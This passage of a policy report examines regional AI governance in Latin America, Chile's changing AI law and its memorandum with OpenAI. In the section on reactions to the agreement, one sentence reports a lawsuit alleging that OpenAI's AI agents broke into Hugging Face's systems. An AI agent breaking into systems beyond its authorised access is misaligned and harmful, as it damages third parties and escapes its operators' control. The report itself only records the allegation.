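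The language may still matter, because a shared goal of sovereignty would give governments a reason to choose regional suppliers or pay for regional infrastructure when foreign services are cheaper. Governments in the region had not generally abandoned the term. In November 2026, ministers from the Ibero-American community, which includes Spain and Portugal, launched an AI alliance in Madrid, partly to strengthen the region's digital, cultural and linguistic sovereignty, as Diario Libre's *Iberoamérica lanza su primera Alianza de IA para reforzar su soberanía digital* (2026) reported. Argentina and Paraguay dissociated themselves from the agreement. If similar disagreements existed in June, the drafters in Santo Domingo might have left out "sovereignty" to keep every government's support, but the two countries may have objected to something else in the Madrid text.

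Benotti said that AI was worsening the exploitation of workers, making junior technology jobs harder for graduates to get and increasing the pressure on experienced staff, and that regional coordination on this was very necessary. In the first roadmap, the governments cited a 2020 OECD estimate that more than 25 per cent of the region's jobs were at risk from automation, compared with an OECD average of 14 per cent. Yet both products under "skills and the future of work" were about training, and neither dealt with pay, conditions or job losses. None of the outputs that the OECD lists for 2026–2027 addresses these issues either, although that list is not complete.

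Globethics (2026) is more favourable. In a regional position paper from July, it counts the three summit declarations as part of the "solid foundation" that Latin America brings to global discussions of AI. This is some evidence that the texts are useful outside the summits, because organisations can cite them as an agreed regional starting point, but it does not show that any government has changed its behaviour.

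Gisselle Burbano, who heads UNESCO's AI ethics work for Latin America from its Montevideo office, proposed a stricter test. She told SciDev.Net that the most important indicator was how many countries turned the commitments into concrete public policies, rather than how many documents the process produced. UNESCO helps to run the process, so Burbano is not an independent judge, but her test is demanding for her own organisation. Most of the first roadmap would not meet it until governments used the guides and methods.

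The test requires a public count of national policies and a way to tell which ones resulted from the summits. The annual reports promised under product 1.2 could supply part of the count, because they were to track progress with UNESCO's and other assessment tools. But a country can complete an assessment without adopting a policy. Attributing policies to the summits is even harder, because UNESCO and CAF also advise governments directly, and a country might have adopted the same policy without any declaration.

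The Dominican Republic shows both difficulties. On the first day of the summit, Batista said the country had an ethical framework for AI ready to launch, drafted with support from CAF and UNESCO, according to Acento's *República Dominicana tiene listo el marco ético para regular la inteligencia artificial*. The same day, Fernández reported that the government would approve an AI ethics code, probably the same document, by decree within days. The code was to regulate how public bodies develop, buy and use AI. Such a decree would meet Burbano's standard for one country, at least in the public sector, but it is unclear whether the government issued it. Hosting the summit may have given officials a deadline for finishing the code, but they could have finished it anyway with the direct help from CAF and UNESCO.

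## Chile's part in regional AI coordination since 2024

Chile handed the chair of the Working Group to Uruguay in early October 2024. Five weeks later, it took over from Uruguay the presidency of eLAC, the region's digital agenda, which ECLAC coordinates. Chile held that post until December 2026. It also had CENIA, whose technical projects did not depend on Chile chairing any regional body. In March 2026, however, President José Antonio Kast's government replaced Boric's, and its science minister, Ximena Lincolao, has put more weight on adopting AI quickly and on agreements with technology companies.

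### Chair of eLAC, 2024–2026

eLAC is almost two decades older than the Santiago process and covers digital policy in general. Governments renew the agenda at a ministerial conference every two years. As ECLAC (2024) describes the system, a group of presiding officers follows up on the agenda with national focal points and working groups, and ECLAC is the technical secretariat.

One of those groups dealt with AI, and Chile helped to run it while it still chaired the Working Group. CEPAL's *Reunión Preparatoria Grupo de trabajo sobre Inteligencia Artificial* (2024) names three coordinators: Chile's science ministry, CENIA and Uruguay's Agesic. The group was meant to be a place for technical debate on how to design AI policy, and it had four tasks:

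- revise the regional AI index for 2024, with statistical checks and more countries
- map the uses of AI in national and local government
- write an instrument for assessing the minimum conditions for using AI in the public sector
- hold workshops on concepts and methods, in coordination with other forums and especially with work on UNESCO's ethical principles

Its term ran only until the ministerial conference at the end of 2024. It is unclear how much of the list it finished or whether governments renewed it. The same two countries were coordinating AI work in both eLAC and the Santiago process, which should have made it easier to keep the two processes separate.

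The ninth eLAC conference took place at ECLAC's headquarters in Santiago on 7–8 November 2024. The delegates approved an agenda for the next two years, eLAC2026, and elected Chile to chair the presiding officers. Brazil, Colombia, the Dominican Republic, Peru, Trinidad and Tobago, and Uruguay became vice-chairs. These included both countries that succeeded Chile as head of the Working Group.

The post seems to have belonged to Chile's government as a whole more than to Etcheverry's ministry. According to eTrade for all, a UN-led e-commerce partnership, the opening speakers included the foreign minister, Alberto van Klaveren, and the transport minister, Juan Carlos Muñoz. MercoPress (2024) reported that van Klaveren wanted the region to use eLAC2026 to explore how to carry out the UN's Global Digital Compact. Panamá América's *Aprueban agenda digital latinoamericana para desarrollar y aprovechar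 la IA* quotes the telecommunications undersecretary, Claudio Araya, on moving to action and using digital technology to raise productivity. These are broader economic aims than those Etcheverry pursued in Santiago in 2023.

Santiago also hosted a parliamentary summit on AI that November. Because legislators vote on AI bills, the summit could have more effect on binding rules than another ministerial text, provided the participants sit on the relevant committees at home.

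The tenth eLAC conference closed in São Paulo on 2 December 2026. Unlike the Working Group's delayed summit in Santo Domingo, it took place in the country and year that governments had agreed on in 2024. La Estrella de Panamá's *América Latina pacta su hoja de ruta hacia la soberanía digital* (2026) reported that 24 countries approved the new agenda, eLAC2028, and that Brazil took over the presidency. Chile had won the post under Boric's government and gave it up under Kast's, so its policy changed with about nine months of its term left.

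AI is now in the agenda's title. According to 24 Horas' *América Latina busca estrechar colaboración para dar impulso a la IA* (2026), eLAC2028's 36 objectives cover the capacities and conditions needed for AI infrastructure and the economic and social changes that AI brings. Marco Llinás, who directs ECLAC's division for productive development, said Latin America did not need to be present at every stage of the AI industry. He thought it could do well in applications for sectors such as farming, and that its cheap, clean energy could attract data centres. But he did not want countries to provide only the land, with no say in how operators manage the data.

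Llinás also wanted Latin America to speak "with a single voice" on AI in international forums, despite the region's ideological differences. Etcheverry had asked for almost exactly the same thing in 2023. An ECLAC official was still making the case three years later, which suggests that governments had not settled the matter in either forum.

### CENIA, the regional index and Latam-GPT

CENIA's best-known regional product is the Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index, or ILIA. It launched at ECLAC's headquarters in 2023, before the Santiago summit. Caribbean Life's *Artificial Intelligence can contribute to transforming development models in the Caribbean* lists the five dimensions of the first edition:

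| Dimension | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Enabling factors | The elements a country needs to develop a robust AI system |
| Research, development and adoption | How much a country researches, builds and uses AI |
| Governance | How far the institutional environment has developed |
| Perception | The main topics on social networks and in digital media |
| Foresight | Academic trends and expert views on AI's effects on society |

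The first three come closest to measuring national capacity. Perception and foresight help describe the debate, but more posts about AI do not make a country better at it. A good governance score may also reflect institutions that exist formally, and finding out whether they protect anyone would take a different kind of study.

At the launch, Etcheverry said the index would help governments make public policy. She also argued that countries that work together on regulation get international standards that reflect their shared values. The index can help with that by showing officials where neighbouring countries have a strategy or regulator that their own country lacks. It compares countries on the same scale, while UNESCO's RAM assesses one country at a time, so the two are more useful together.

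CENIA, a Chilean centre, compiles the ranking, and Chile's ministry has cited the country's strong result as proof of leadership. Both helped coordinate the eLAC group that was to revise the index. This overlap is awkward, but it does not mean that the scores are wrong. Uruguay and ECLAC were also in the group, which was to do the statistical work with eLAC's own measurement commission. Still, other governments would have more reason to trust the results if an institution outside Chile checked the method and data for each edition.

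CENIA also leads Latam-GPT, a project to build a large language model with data and expertise from institutions across the region. Many commercial models learn mostly from English text and have much less material on Latin American history, law and everyday speech. A regional model could narrow that gap, and building one together is a more practical form of cooperation than a declaration. The project does not fully address the concern Etcheverry raised with le Priol about speakers of indigenous languages who have no phone or computer. If people have left few written records online, someone has to collect new data with them and agree on how developers may use it.

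In 2026 CENIA concluded an agreement with UNESCO that gives it a direct link to half of the Working Group's secretariat, whichever country holds the chair. Chile's influence through CENIA may last longer than its influence through a presidency, because the chair rotates, while officials in other countries may keep using an index or a model for years if it is good enough.

### A new government and a different AI law

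Lincolao inherited a bill that Boric's government had sent to Congress in 2024. It sorts AI systems by risk and sets the strictest rules for those that could do the most harm. In August 2026, Arriaza reported in *Ministerio de Ciencia fija seis ejes para 2026-2030* that the ministry had set six priorities for the rest of the government's term and was preparing a new AI bill. Lincolao said Chile had to create with AI and not just consume it.

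She explained the change in October. She wants to replace the risk categories with a flexible framework law that leaves room for the technology to develop, according to Gómez (2026), in *Ximena Lincolao*. A framework law usually sets general principles and leaves the details to later rules. Arriaza described a new bill and Gómez described a change to the existing one, so it is not entirely clear whether the government will introduce a new bill or rewrite the one already in Congress.

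Lincolao calls the choice between innovation and safety a "false dilemma". She also wants a different tone in the debate because she thinks fear paralyses people. But she told Gómez that AI would increase unemployment, and she is counting on training to help workers adapt.

The "false dilemma" argument is generally reasonable, since people are more likely to use a system they can trust and a clear law can help a company plan, but it supports risk categories as much as a framework law. Supporters of the older bill could make the same argument, because sorting systems by risk is meant to leave most of them alone and concentrate the duties on a few. In practice, the two approaches differ in who decides what counts as dangerous, and when. Under the risk-based approach, Congress settles much of this in advance and may get it wrong as the technology changes. A framework law lets the government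 adjust faster, but if the detailed rules come late or never, companies have few specific duties.

Neither approach conflicts with the Santiago or Montevideo declarations, so Chile, which had led the process, could change direction without breaking any promise it had made in them. This makes it easier to keep governments in the process, but the process does little to hold a country to a policy after an election.

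### The agreement with OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, Lincolao and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed a memorandum of understanding in San Francisco under OpenAI for Countries, the company's programme of agreements with governments. Chile is the first Latin American country to join. Lincolao said ten other countries had joined, including South Korea, the United Kingdom and Germany.

GDA's *Así es el acuerdo entre OpenAI y el MinCiencia que firmó Lincolao* (2026), a report from the Chilean newspaper *El Mercurio*, describes the three-page agreement between OpenAI and Chile's science ministry. Its aims are to improve public services, train officials, explore support for the ministry's technology infrastructure and help Chilean start-ups. The two sides will consider using ChatGPT Work, the programming tool Codex, ChatGPT Edu, and products for health and cybersecurity. Neither side commits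 to invest, buy a minimum amount or build infrastructure in Chile, and any purchase needs a separate agreement.

A joint committee will meet every month and judge progress by time saved, service quality and user satisfaction, according to 24 Horas' *Chile y OpenAI sellan inédito acuerdo en Latinoamérica para modernizar servicios públicos* (2026). These are sensible measures of convenience, but a government would also need to count errors, especially in health, where a quick answer that is wrong can be worse than a slow one.

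Most of the criticism concerned data. The memorandum does not transfer data to OpenAI or authorise it to use state databases, and it leaves the terms for data processing and security to future contracts. Claudia López, a researcher interviewed for Cooperativa's *Datos estatales* (2026), warned that those contracts could concentrate citizens' information with a single supplier. Her concern fits the text better than the claim that the government has already handed over data, because the memorandum makes OpenAI an obvious candidate for those contracts.

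The text also has confidentiality terms and allows for paid services, according to El Mostrador's *Acuerdo del Gobierno con OpenAI bajo la lupa* (2026). Opposition politicians took the matter to the Comptroller General, who checks the legality of government acts, and asked why the ministry had chosen this company. On 21 November, 24 Horas' *Contraloría oficia a Lincolao por acuerdo con OpenAI y pide antecedentes* (2026) reported that the Comptroller had given the ministry ten working days to provide information, after a submission from the deputy Jaime Araya. That deadline fell in early December, and no answer from the ministry appears to be public.

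Opinion outside politics was divided. The computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a winner of Chile's national prize for applied and technological sciences, asked whether Chile wanted to depend on a company with so few ethics. On the day of the signing, California sued OpenAI over alleged security failures, after the company's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in July. Patricio Cofré, a partner at the consultancy EY, welcomed the focus on training officials and simplifying procedures, but said the hard part would be carrying this out with clear rules on data and measurable results.

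### Etcheverry's objections and the reply

Etcheverry is now vice-rector for research at the Universidad Alberto Hurtado in Santiago. She called the agreement worrying and made three main objections.

Etcheverry's most specific complaint was about transparency. According to CNN Chile's *Exministra Etcheverry cuestiona acuerdo de IA entre Lincolao y OpenAI* (2026), she said the public needed to know who the partner was, what the collaboration involved and what each side would exchange. She argued that the government should have been ready to show the content if it was harmless, and that failing to expect questions was politically clumsy at the least. She added that the ministry seemed to be skipping the protocols that make such agreements transparent and lawful.

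She also objected on grounds of sovereignty. Cooperativa's *Exministra Etcheverry cuestionó acuerdo del Gobierno con OpenAI* (2026) used her words "States are, above all, sovereign" as its headline quotation. She was concerned about the nature of OpenAI as a company and pointed to its lawsuits in the United States over cybersecurity and the protection of minors. She did not oppose partnerships between government and business in general, and had once worked in public policy for Amazon Web Services. Finally, she objected that Chile had no technology strategy for the agreement to serve.

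Lincolao answered in a letter to *El Mercurio*, summarised in CNN Chile's *Chile quiere jugar en las grandes ligas de la innovación global* (2026). She presented the memorandum as scientific and technological diplomacy, one of several partnerships meant to build Chile's own capacities. She cited another with the voice AI company ElevenLabs, which is to give 185 Chilean start-ups access to its technology. She wrote that adopting AI could not mean handing over Chileans' data. She has also said that the foreign ministry reviewed and authorised the memorandum, and that any commercial contract would go through a public tender.

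This reply is fair on data and procedure. A memorandum with no purchase is different from a contract, and the foreign ministry's review is some evidence against the charge that Lincolao ignored the normal steps. The Comptroller is better placed than either minister to decide whether she followed all of them. But by the time of a later tender, OpenAI may have met officials every month, learned what they need and trained some of them on its products, which would give it an advantage over other bidders. To make the competition fair, the ministry would probably have to share with them what it had told OpenAI, and the confidentiality terms could make that difficult.

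Lincolao's reply on strategy is weaker. She said the government had signed the agreement "to put together a solid strategy for Chile", according to Puranoticia's *Ministra Lincolao defiende acuerdo con OpenAI* (2026). This partly concedes Etcheverry's point, since a company that hopes to sell to the state would be helping to plan what the state needs. The ministry's six priorities from August gave Chile some plan, but they did not yet amount to a policy for choosing suppliers.

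Both ministers appeal to sovereignty, though they seem to mean different things by it. After the signing, Lincolao said Chileans were creators of sovereign technology and not passengers. In her view, the country gains independence by building its own products, even on foreign models. Etcheverry emphasizes the state's freedom to set the terms. Two weeks later in São Paulo, Llinás defined sovereignty more practically. He said countries should be able to buy technology with good information, and recommended having several suppliers to avoid depending on one. He was speaking about the region, but his standard also applies quite well to Chile's agreement. The memorandum could meet it if later contracts let the state move its data and switch to a competitor at a reasonable cost.

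The dispute came at a bad time for the ministry. On 19 November, Kast accepted the resignation of its undersecretary, Carolina Rossi, who had disagreed with Lincolao for weeks over dismissals. Rossi's predecessor had left in May, also after differences with the minister, and the government's spokesman admitted that the ministry had not worked as expected. Regional coordination depends on officials staying long enough to get to know their counterparts, so this turnover may limit Chile's influence as much as any change of policy.

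### Chile in Santo Domingo and Madrid

It is unclear whether Chile took part in the Santo Domingo summit of June 2026. There seems to be no public list of delegations, and the main accounts do not mention a Chilean minister or official. The first undersecretary had left a month earlier, which might have made a senior visit harder to arrange, but that is speculation.

Ministers launched the Ibero-American AI Alliance in Madrid on 3 November 2026. Diario Libre reported broad consensus on the alliance's Madrid Declaration and named only Argentina and Paraguay as dissenting, so Chile most likely accepted the text, or at least did not oppose it in public. Andrés Allamand, the Ibero-American secretary-general, opened the Madrid forum with Spain's digital minister. He is a former Chilean foreign minister, but he now serves the whole Ibero-American community, so his presence is not evidence of Chile's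 position.

In her letter, Lincolao highlighted OpenAI, ElevenLabs and the Kyoto Vision, which Chile signed with 16 other countries, as examples of Chile's AI diplomacy. None of these is part of the Santiago process. Her choice suggests that the government sees regional coordination as one option among several, whereas Etcheverry had made it the centre of her international policy. However, a letter defending one agreement is a poor guide to a ministry's wider work, and it does not show that Chile has left the Santiago process.

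### Overlap between the forums

| Forum | Who takes part | Chile's role since October 2024 | Work on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working Group and its summits | National governments, with UNESCO and CAF | Former chair; role in 2026 unclear | Guides, studies and training on ethical AI |
| eLAC | National governments, with ECLAC | Chair until December 2026 | Infrastructure, skills and economic use |
| CENIA's projects | Research centres and other institutions | Leader | Regional index and Latam-GPT |
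| Parliamentary summit | Legislators | Host in November 2024 | Dialogue between parliaments |
| Ibero-American AI Alliance | Latin American countries, Spain and Portugal | Position not clear | Responsible AI and digital sovereignty |

In principle, these forums complement one another. The Working Group concentrates on ethics and regulation, eLAC on the economy and infrastructure, and CENIA on data and technical tools. eLAC also reaches countries outside the Santiago process. According to ECLAC, Barbados and Antigua and Barbuda attended the 2024 eLAC conference, though neither had signed the declaration in 2023. eLAC's work could also continue when the Dominican Republic postponed its summit.

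The overlap is clearest in the studies. At the São Paulo conference, ECLAC presented a study of high-performance computing in Latin America, including opportunities for cooperation, although the Working Group's first roadmap already included such a study. ECLAC also presented a guide to a regional digital skills framework, which is similar to the roadmap's AI literacy framework. The two frameworks could fit together, since one is broader than the other. The need for two computing studies is less clear. The Working Group may have decided to rely on ECLAC's, which would be sensible and would match the ministers' request in Montevideo to coordinate with eLAC, but no public document seems to confirm this.

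Duplication burdens small governments the most. Between late June and early December 2026, the officials responsible for AI could have attended ministerial meetings in Santo Domingo, Madrid and São Paulo, each with its own text to negotiate. A large country can send different people to each meeting, but in a small one the same few officials may have to prepare for all three and carry out the results.

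As eLAC's chair, with Uruguay and the Dominican Republic among the vice-chairs, Chile was well placed to reduce this problem by proposing a single work plan on computing or skills and deciding which secretariat would do each part. There is no sign that it did so under either government. Brazil now chairs eLAC and the Dominican Republic leads the Working Group, so an agreement to divide the work would have to come mainly from them.
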